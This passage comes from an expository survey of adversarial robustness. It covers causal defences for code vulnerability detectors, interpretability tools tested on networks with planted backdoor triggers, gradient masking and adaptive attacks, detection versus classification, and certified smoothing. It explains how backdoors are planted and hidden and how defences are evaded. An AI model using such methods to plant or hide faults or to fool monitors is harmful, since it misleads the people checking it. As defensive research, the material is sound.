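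Their defence, CausalVul, assumes a causal graph in which hidden factors such as a developer's experience influence both the style of the code and the chance of a flaw. Inexperienced developers might favour the name "myvar" and also make more mistakes, so the name would predict flaws without causing any. To cancel its influence, CausalVul works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on two inputs: a summary r of the function, and a summary m of another function with the same label and similar names or library calls. This encourages the classifier to read the names and calls from m.
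2. To classify a new function, keep its own r but combine it with the m of 40 functions chosen at random.
3. Average the 40 answers:

$$P(y\mid do(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} P(y\mid r, m_i)$$

When the test code contained the misleading library calls, the best version of CausalVul raised UniXcoder's score on Devign from 0.35 to 0.57 and CodeBERT's from 0.52 to 0.62. Scores on unaltered code also rose, by 0.02 to 0.05. When the two models were trained on the Big-Vul dataset and tested on Devign, CausalVul raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.14. When they were trained on Devign and tested on Big-Vul, it added only 0.01 or 0.02.

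The results are weaker evidence for CausalVul than they look. Rahman and colleagues chose the changes that did the most damage to the original networks, rather than to CausalVul, so an attacker who searched for names that mislead CausalVul might do more harm. Two versions of the defence lowered the score of a third network, GraphCodeBERT, from 0.47 to 0.35 in one case and 0.39 in the other. On Big-Vul, where only about 6% of functions are vulnerable, no network scored above 0.10 when the test combined new names with misleading calls, with or without the defence.

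The F1 scores on Devign also need a baseline. Rahman and colleagues say that 53.22% of its functions are vulnerable. If the test set has the same share and the score refers to the vulnerable class, a program that labelled every function vulnerable would score 0.69, higher than any of the networks. Some of the improvement could therefore come from predicting "vulnerable" more often.

The names of library functions sometimes matter. In the memory leak, the program reserves memory with one call and fails to release it with another, so a defence that ignored all library calls would discard evidence of the flaw. The inserted calls are harmless only because they never run.

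### Are non-robust features simply spurious?

Some causal defences treat non-robust and spurious features as the same thing. Hua and colleagues suggest that networks are vulnerable because they rely on backgrounds, colours and camera angles. Rahman and colleagues describe variable names as non-robust features that correlate spuriously with the label. If non-robust and spurious features were always the same, removing spurious features would also defend against attacks.

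But a feature may survive only an attack, only a change of conditions, both, or neither. These examples show each case for an attacker who can make only faint changes to the input.

| | Stays predictive when conditions change | Fails when conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Robust to faint changes | The shape of a dog | Blue water behind a sea turtle; a hospital's metal token |
| Non-robust to faint changes | The fine texture of a dog's nose | A faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner |

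Blue water is the clearest counterexample, since a faint perturbation cannot remove it but it stops being useful on a beach.

A feature can also be fragile without being spurious. Suppose the faint measurement in the earlier dog and cat example records traces of a protein that only dogs produce. The measurement would be causally tied to the label and would work in every country and with every breed, but an attacker who could shift the recorded value by 0.1 would still reverse it. The texture of a dog's nose may be a similar case in real photographs, although there is limited evidence that networks rely on such textures.

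The two categories overlap more in source code than in photographs. An attacker can rename variables, but names also differ naturally when a network is given code from another team, so a method that stops the network from relying on names can help with both. In photographs, a change of scene and a faint perturbation are very different, so a defence against one may do little against the other.

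## Sorting features by inspection

A defender who cannot draw a causal graph can still show people which features a trained network uses and let them remove any that look wrong. In a well-known success from 2016, researchers used an explanation tool to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recall in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Anyone can object to this, because snow is not part of a wolf. Rieger and colleagues (2020) showed that correcting a network's explanations during training can help it avoid such shortcuts.

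Sorting features by inspection works as a defence only if the display accurately shows what the network does and people can tell from it which features are illegitimate.

### How the tools work

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each pixel matters to the network's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient of F_k, the network's score for class k:

$$M(x) = |\nabla_x F_k(x)|$$

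A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. The fast gradient sign method attacks a network using almost the same gradient, but it keeps only the sign at each pixel, while the map keeps only the size.

SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while it works backwards through the layers. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

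$$M(x) = (x-\bar x)\int_0^1 \nabla_x F_k\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the blank image to 1 at the real one. Suppose the score rises steadily with one pixel's brightness, reaches 1 when the brightness is 0.5, and stays there. If the pixel is fully bright, a small change to it doesn't change the score, so the plain gradient is 0. The integrated version gives 1, the pixel's full contribution.

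A saliency map explains one answer about one image. Feature visualisation aims to show what a unit inside the network responds to in general. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to find the image that excites the unit most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, a_j(x)$$

where a_j is the activation of unit j. As Singla and Feizi (2021) note in *Salient ImageNet*, this search often produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking ones. The constraints make the pictures easier to interpret, but they can also remove the inscrutable patterns that a defender most needs to find.

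A defender can avoid artificial images by collecting the photographs that activate a unit most and describing what they have in common. The resulting label can be accurate without revealing a weakness. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 if the picture contains an ear and 0 if it doesn't, plus 50 times the strength of a faint pattern. In ordinary photographs the pattern's strength stays between −0.002 and 0.002, so it contributes at most 0.1, and the top photographs all show ears. The defender therefore labels the unit "ear". An attacker who raises the pattern's strength to 0.03 adds 1.5 to the activation, more than a real ear does.

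Single units often respond to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder therefore looks for directions in a layer's output instead of units. It rebuilds the output h from a few learned directions d_k, each with a strength z_k that cannot be negative. Training minimises

$$\Big\lVert h-\sum_k z_k d_k\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt output, the second favours using few directions, and λ sets the balance between them. People can then label each direction by looking at the images that activate it most.

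Even an autoencoder that has learned the right directions can be misleading. In the earlier example, a layer with two dimensions stores whiskers as (1, 0), grass as (0.5, 0.87) and a fence as (0.5, −0.87). A picture containing both grass and a fence gives (1, 0), the same output as whiskers. The autoencoder will label this output as whiskers, because one direction is sparser than two. The label matches what the network will detect, but a reader can't tell from it that grass and a fence were responsible.

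### Finding a feature nobody suspects

Researchers can test these tools by planting a feature in a network, so they know the right answer in advance. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one case, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of every child before puberty and trained a network to estimate the stage of bone development. They called a network defective if adding the feature to other images switched its answer to the class paired with it more than 85% of the time. In a sound network, each feature did this less than 10% of the time.

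They then gave images with the tag to both kinds of network and compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 means two maps are identical, and unrelated images usually score well below 0.1.

| Saliency method | Hand X-rays, defective network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dog breeds, defective network | Dog breeds, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
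| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The saliency maps highlight the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it as when the network relies on it. On dog photographs, the sound network's plain gradient maps matched the ideal better than the defective network's did. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

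One possible reason is that the maps partly mark edges. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 saliency tools on images containing a planted patch that controlled the network's answer. Most located the patch little or no better than a simple edge detector. A printed tag has many sharp edges, so a map that favours edges will mark it whether or not the network uses the tag.

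A practitioner who does not suspect the tag has no particular reason to inspect images that contain one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on hand X-rays without the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the maps give no clear sign of the defect. By their own rule of thumb, though, scores below 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so those methods' maps did differ. This difference would help a practitioner little, because they have no version of the network without the defect to compare against, and the map cannot highlight the tag when the image doesn't contain it.

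The blurred background was harder still. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed it, even on images that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tried a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer, and a concept test, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The table gives median ratings.

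| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received a warning and saw the concept test tended to reject the defective network. That test requires someone to think of the cue and collect examples of it. Among people who received no warning, SmoothGrad and the concept test still lowered the median rating from 4 for the sound network to 3 for the defective one, so they may raise doubts. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a defender needs people to identify the faulty feature, which is harder than becoming less confident.

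*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. It proposes a way to compare explanation tools of all kinds on this task, and argues that some may reveal cues the user does not already know.

Casper and colleagues let people search for faults with tools that build a trigger from scratch. They planted 12 faults in a network trained on ImageNet by altering a small share of its training images. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label images "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Another four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and the last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label photographs "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 points, so an ordinary test would reveal little.

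They compared nine tools, including four versions of feature visualisation. Ten groups of 100 people looked at pictures produced by a single tool or by all nine, then each person chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool, and no tool worked in general for the style triggers. People did best with all nine tools combined, but the lead was not statistically significant.

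The conditions favoured the tools. As in the earlier experiment with adversarial images, people only had to choose from a list. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. They also chose triggers that the public would easily recognise, and a faint pattern with no name could not have been listed among the eight options.

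Visualising units inside the network helped less than visualising the output unit for the wrong class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that many of the units visualised had little to do with the fault. This is a problem for a defender who plans to inspect a network unit by unit.

### What a visualisation says about other images

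A picture that strongly excites a network's "cat" unit does not necessarily show how the network recognises cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on the last layer of Inception-V1, a standard image network, where each unit stands for a known class.

If a visualisation shows the features a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. The researchers also showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualisations while barely changing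 its outputs on natural images.

A better search would not solve the problem, because a function's highest and lowest points reveal little about the rest of it. Suppose a unit's activation depends on a single number x between 0 and 1, and rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 without ever falling. At x = 0.5, the activation could be 0.01 or 0.99, and feature visualisation would return the same two end points in either case.

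Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this for neural networks, including trained ones. Someone who knows only a unit's maximum and minimum activation, and the images that produce them, can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. No method of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly predicting whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Full guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

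The theorem concerns the worst error over all possible inputs, so a visualisation may still be informative about most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside real images. This is reasonable advice for someone studying a network, but a defender has more reason to worry about the worst case because the attacker chooses the input.

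### Letting people sort the features

Singla and Feizi had people sort features on a large scale. They define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that tends to appear with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in photographs of plasters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a network that has undergone adversarial training. The one they used has 2,048 features in its second-to-last layer.
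2. For each class, select the five features that contribute most to it. A feature's contribution is its average value on images that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class.
3. Show each feature to five online workers. They see the five photographs that excite it most, heat maps of the regions responsible, and copies of the photographs altered to excite it further.
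4. Ask whether the feature belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers choose one of the last two, the feature counts as spurious.

The altered photographs help when a heat map is ambiguous. In one case, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it. The alteration amplified the wires, which showed that the feature responds to them and not to the cougar.

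Workers judged 160 of 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000. In 15 classes, all five leading features were spurious. A further check tested whether each label still fitted when the feature was strongly active in other photographs of the class. It did for 96.48% of the core features and 86.83% of the spurious ones, so a designer who deleted the features labelled spurious would sometimes be relying on a label that failed this check.

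Singla and Feizi used the heat maps to mark core and spurious regions in 52,521 photographs, then added noise to those regions to see which ones other networks relied on. For pictures of a drake, noise in any of the spurious regions lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, the loss of accuracy did not differ significantly between noise in core regions and noise in spurious regions.

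People can therefore sort many features quickly and cheaply when they recognise them. But these features were recognisable largely because they came from a network whose adversarial training had already discouraged fragile ones. The workers never saw the faint patterns that an ordinary network uses. The noise test does not isolate those patterns either, because noise disturbs everything in a region at once, so a fragile texture on a dog's nose would count as part of a core region.

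The workers also saw only five of the 2,048 features for each class. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss features with no specific location in the image, such as signs of a person's race or gender, because neither a heat map nor an altered photograph would show them clearly. Signs of race or gender are among the features a hospital most wants to find.

### Sparse autoencoders under closer testing

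Sparse autoencoders could, in principle, find human-recognisable features in an ordinary network, without adversarial training. Researchers usually evaluate them indirectly, for example by checking how well a short description of a feature predicts when it will be active, or how much the network's output changes when they alter the feature's strength. Shi and colleagues point out that these tests support different claims. A feature can match its description perfectly even if the network doesn't use it, and removing such a feature would not protect against attacks.

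Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result in which Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score on these evaluations therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. Researchers also need to show that a trained autoencoder does clearly better than one with near-random directions.

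Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders that score well but split one of the network's features into several directions. Suppose "grass" is split into "grass in sunlight", "grass in shade" and "grass behind an animal". If a designer deletes only the "grass in sunlight" direction, the network can still use grass in the other two settings. Their survey also lists instability between training runs as a known problem, so a second autoencoder trained on the same network may give the designer a different list to sort.

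Despite these findings, Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features support useful detection and intervention in particular settings. But to justify deleting a feature, they would want stronger evidence than a convincing label. Someone has to intervene on the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

### Features that nobody recognises

Even with a perfect display, people could judge only the features they recognise. They could reject an inscrutable feature, but the model would then lose accuracy, as a classifier of dogs and cats does without the faint measurement. Otherwise, they would have to accept the feature without judging it.

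Better displays may make some inscrutable features understandable, but they do not always work. One might have helped Zech and colleagues notice the reversed emergency X-rays sooner, which they found only by going through the images by hand. Heat maps of retinal photographs, however, highlighted the optic disc but did not show what there indicates a patient's sex. A pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels may have no short description.

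Another reply is that people can judge a feature without recognising it. They could check whether it remains predictive at other hospitals, or whether an attack within the budget can reverse it. These tests are often a better way to decide, but they don't rely on inspection, since they would also work on a feature that nobody had looked at.

### Explanations that double as attacks

Recognisable features can also be exploited. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a bank whose system has learned from past loans that people with more pets are more likely to repay. Everyone understands what "number of pets" means, but an applicant can get a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, and the bank will probably never check.

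An inspector has to consider what an attacker can change, as the designer of a spam filter does, as well as what a feature means. A sensible inspector might remove pets because they have nothing to do with creditworthiness, but would surely keep salary, which an applicant can also lie about. The bank can protect itself against that lie by asking for payslips, but not by looking at the feature more carefully.

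Guards at an airport may notice the patterned glasses, but a visible attack on an online loan portal is more likely to go unnoticed because no person reads the form.

Freiesleben's main subject is a kind of explanation that inspectors and customers often receive. A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would have produced a different decision. It might inform a rejected applicant that the bank would have accepted her with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. A common way to find such a change is to solve

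$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')+\lambda\,d'\big(f(x'),y_{des}\big)$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the system's answer and y_des is the desired answer. The distance d measures how much the input has changed, d′ measures how far the answer is from the desired one, and λ sets the balance between the two. If x is a photograph of a panda and the desired answer is "gibbon", the same search can produce an adversarial example.

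Even in the loan example, the choice of distance can decide which kind of change the search returns. Freiesleben describes an applicant with a salary of €28,000 and one pet, who could get the loan by earning €1,000 more or by buying two more pets. If the distance treats one pet as equal to €1,000, the search returns the extra salary because it is the smaller change, but if one pet equals €100, the search returns the pets.

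Some researchers have concluded that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought the two measured distance differently. Browne and Swift (2020) regard them as mathematically equivalent and distinguish them by whether the changed inputs are meaningful to people, such as salaries rather than single pixels.

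Freiesleben replies with the case of a perfect image classifier. It would still have counterfactuals, since for any picture of a 3 there is some closest picture that it calls a 9. It would have no adversarial examples, because all its answers are correct. So the two cannot be the same, even if one search can find both. He proposes two differences:

- An adversarial example must be misclassified. A counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly.
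- A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible. An adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes.

He considers misclassification the more important difference. Closeness matters because a counterfactual should not include changes that had no effect. Suppose a woman would have got the loan with a higher salary alone. If the explanation describes a man with that salary, she may wrongly conclude that her sex counted against her.

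The two ways of getting the loan also differ in whether the bank misclassifies the applicant. Its approval is correct if a higher salary really makes her able to repay, but wrong if she was rightly rejected and merely invents some pets. Miller and colleagues likewise distinguish improvement from gaming by whether the true label has changed.

Freiesleben also explains why the search tends to produce explanations from tables and attacks from photographs. A table usually has a few meaningful columns, and researchers choose distance measures that favour changing only one or two. An image has so many pixels that the training photographs cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The nearest input with a different answer is therefore likely to be one for which the network had no similar training examples and gives an unreliable answer.

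This makes it hard to sort features by inspection. The formula contains the system's answer and the desired answer, but not the correct one, so the result doesn't show whether the search has found a legitimate reason for the decision or a way to fool the system. Someone has to supply the correct label, which Freiesleben accepts may be expensive or impossible to obtain. He suggests defining an adversarial example as a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the prediction. That would require at least part of a causal model, and he doubts that causal models are the right way to describe individual pixels.

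In Casper and colleagues' test, most of the best tools for finding planted faults were adapted from methods for attacking networks. An explanation can also reveal enough about a system to help someone attack it. If a bank explains every rejection by listing the smallest changes that would have led to approval, it gives honest applicants useful advice but also shows dishonest ones what to falsify.

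## Judging a defence that claims to have separated them

A defence that discards the features an attacker can reverse should make a classifier harder to fool. But a classifier whose features are as fragile as before can also appear hard to fool if the attack used in the test doesn't work on it. The usual cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist close to the input but the gradient no longer points towards them.

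The earlier example of dogs and cats shows how easily this can happen. The faint measurement is +0.01 for every dog and −0.01 for every cat. Suppose a classifier scores an animal 1 if its measurement is positive and 0 otherwise. A tiny shift in the measurement leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves from its starting point. The measured robust accuracy is 100%, yet an attacker who shifts each measurement by 0.1 towards the other class fools the classifier on every animal.

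### From the threat model to the score

Most proposed defences have failed soon after publication. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to poor testing and describes how to test defences properly.

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which includes what the attacker wants to achieve. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the threat model. For example, an attack of length 3 may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute a claim of robustness to perturbations up to a Euclidean length of 1.5.

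The tester should then assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the system's answers. A secret list of discarded features would probably meet neither condition. Replacing it would mean retraining the network, and an attacker could learn a lot about it by altering inputs and watching the answers.

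Adaptive evaluation means testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. The tester has to work out why the defence might stop existing attacks, then design one that avoids the obstacle. A standard attack with its usual settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those settings against older defences. Random testing is not enough either, because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

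Even a good attack gives only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. If the attack leaves 60% of answers correct, the true robust accuracy is 60% or less, and a better attack may lower that limit. The tester therefore needs ways to notice when an attack is failing for reasons other than the model's robustness.

One check is to increase the attacker's budget. Robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes all the smaller changes. When the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, robust accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports that a small network kept 16% accuracy against one standard attack with an unlimited budget, and attributes this to gradient masking. Passing this check is only weak reassurance, because an attack can succeed with an enormous budget and still miss most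 of the adversarial examples within a budget of 8/255.

A tester can find other failures by comparing several unrelated attacks, at least one of which should work without gradients. An attacker with full access to a network can do everything an outsider can, so if the outsider's attack succeeds more often, the attack with full access must be faulty. The tester should count an image as safe only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 40 different ones. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they show that it is at most 20%.

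*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a more demanding comparison by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by the worst case across attacks, even where their average robustness had improved. A claim that a defence resists one kind of perturbation can still be true, but the defence may fail against other kinds. The review also finds that no single procedure yet handles gradient masking in every kind of system.

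Finally, the results should include both clean and robust accuracy. A program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly stable under attack. With ten equally common classes, it scores 10% on both measures, and only the clean accuracy shows that it is useless rather than fragile. For the same reason, the results should include a detector's false alarms on ordinary inputs.

A defence that passes all these checks is probably robust, but not necessarily because it uses better features. Crawford and colleagues found, for example, that the gain from sharpness-aware minimisation seems to have come from removing bugs. To test whether sorting features caused a gain, a researcher could discard the same number of features at random. If robustness improves just as much, the sorting did not cause the gain.

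### Why detection is not an easy way out

A defender might reject any input that seems to contain an illegitimate feature instead of trying to classify every input correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely linked, even though rejection looks easier because the system only has to detect that something is wrong.

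A detector here is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same correct label or rejects the image. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that resists attacks of half the size:

1. An attacker changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away.
2. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label. It must be correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
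3. If the detector rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives that image.
4. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
5. Whichever image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x. The image is therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct.

The new classifier is at least as accurate as the detector on clean images, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

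The classifier is impractical because its third step searches all the images near a given one, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a deep network. Tramèr argues that the result still matters. Building the classifier takes no more training data than building the detector did, and nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by running a slow search when it is in use. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which suggests that a shortage of data is the main limit. If so, a claimed breakthrough in detection deserves as much doubt as one in classification. The proof does not establish this last step, which is a judgement about the state of the art.

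One can apply the argument to a published detector by subtracting all its error rates from 100%. A detector from 2021 misclassified 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, raised false alarms on 20% and missed 19% of attacks with a Euclidean budget of 4. That implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which in turn implies that a slow classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that budget. The same detector was also claimed to resist perturbations of length 8.9 on handwritten digits, which is more than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

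Of the 14 detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, although none of their designers had claimed one. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks defeated many of the detectors. The best provable results for the two tasks were close, with a robust accuracy of 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

The proof works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It does not apply to stickers and patches, whose size researchers usually measure by the number of adjacent pixels they cover.

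### A claim and its re-evaluation

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) designed a defence meant to make a network's perception of images more like a person's. Their network receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts that imitate eye movements. They also noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly respond as they would to a dog. The defence therefore combines predictions from many layers, using a rule that stops any single layer from dominating.

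The results looked impressive. Without adversarial training, the defence nearly matched the 73.7% robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench. It also beat the leading entry on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, which had 42.7%. When the researchers changed an image to make the network assign it to a particular class, the changes often looked like that class to people. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

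In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with an attack adapted to the defence. All the figures below are for a budget of 8/255.

| Model and test | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim, three models combined, AutoAttack | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
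| Original claim, with adversarial training added, AutoAttack | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Re-evaluation, AutoAttack | 88.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% | 47.9% |
| Re-evaluation, adaptive attack | 88.9% | 10.9% | 64.1% | 13.6% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where only the attack differs. The models behind the first two rows were not public, so Zhang and colleagues trained single models with the released code. Both samples were small: the re-evaluation used 100 test images, and the original CIFAR-10 figures used 128. With 128 images, chance could move a result of 72% by about 8 points either way, but it could not explain a fall of 50 points.

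The first version of the re-evaluation, in November 2024, reported a robust accuracy near zero, but Fort then found an error in its code. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), the perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255 after 20. The re-evaluators acknowledged the mistake, fixed it and published the figures in the table. They now save every attacked image and use a separate program to check it against the original.

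Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence while staying within the budget, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This does not contradict the 13.6% figure, because the models and attacks differ. Both figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. The defence kept some robustness under either attack, though much less than its designers first reported.

Some successful attacks may also have changed what people see. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures, one of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of possible answers. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. This is weak evidence, because there were only two pictures and people chose from a short list, but it fits the earlier finding by Bartoldson and colleagues that a budget of 8/255 can change what some tiny photographs show. Zhang and colleagues found that only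 some of their own perturbations made sense to people.

The claim was persuasive because the changes looked meaningful to people, which suggests that a network has learned recognisable features. Robust networks often have this property, but this network had it with little robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that the same was true of an earlier defence, ME-Net. A defender who sorts features therefore can't rely on this property alone as evidence of robustness.

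To check whether an attack is strong enough, a tester can replace the network's last layer with one that guarantees an adversarial example near every input, then run the attack. An adequate attack should find one every time, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time. Increasing the budget would not have exposed this weakness, because attacks with unlimited budgets worked well on this defence. The re-evaluation needed no new methods, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should try every known one before claiming robustness.

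### Guarantees that need no sorting

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some distance of an input can change the model's prediction. This proof, called a certificate, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. The proof does not require the defender to decide which features are legitimate.

Randomised smoothing is a certified method that works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f, usually trained on noisy images. To classify an image x, they add random noise to many copies of it, run f on each copy and take a vote:

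$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is the noise and σ its standard deviation for each pixel value. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below R can change the answer of the smoothed classifier g, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

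The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With noise of 0.5, a vote of 99% to 1% therefore gives a radius of 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small perturbation barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around an image. Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever f is, a perturbation of length r can lower the winner's share to no less than

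$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, the share is at least 91% when r is 0.5 and at least 63% when r is 1. It can fall to 50% only when r reaches 1.16. So even if f relies heavily on a fragile feature, an attacker who reverses that feature with a change smaller than 1.16 cannot overturn the result.

On ImageNet, a larger guaranteed radius came at the price of lower accuracy.

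| Guaranteed radius | Clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

These radii are small for a large photograph. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a single pixel by the full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 8/255. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture, alters each value by less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. The certificate does not cover patterned glasses, rotations or any other change that exceeds the radius. This method cannot guarantee more than a Euclidean ball if only the votes are known. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that use other kinds of noise to certify other shapes,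 along with a line of negative results about smoothing.

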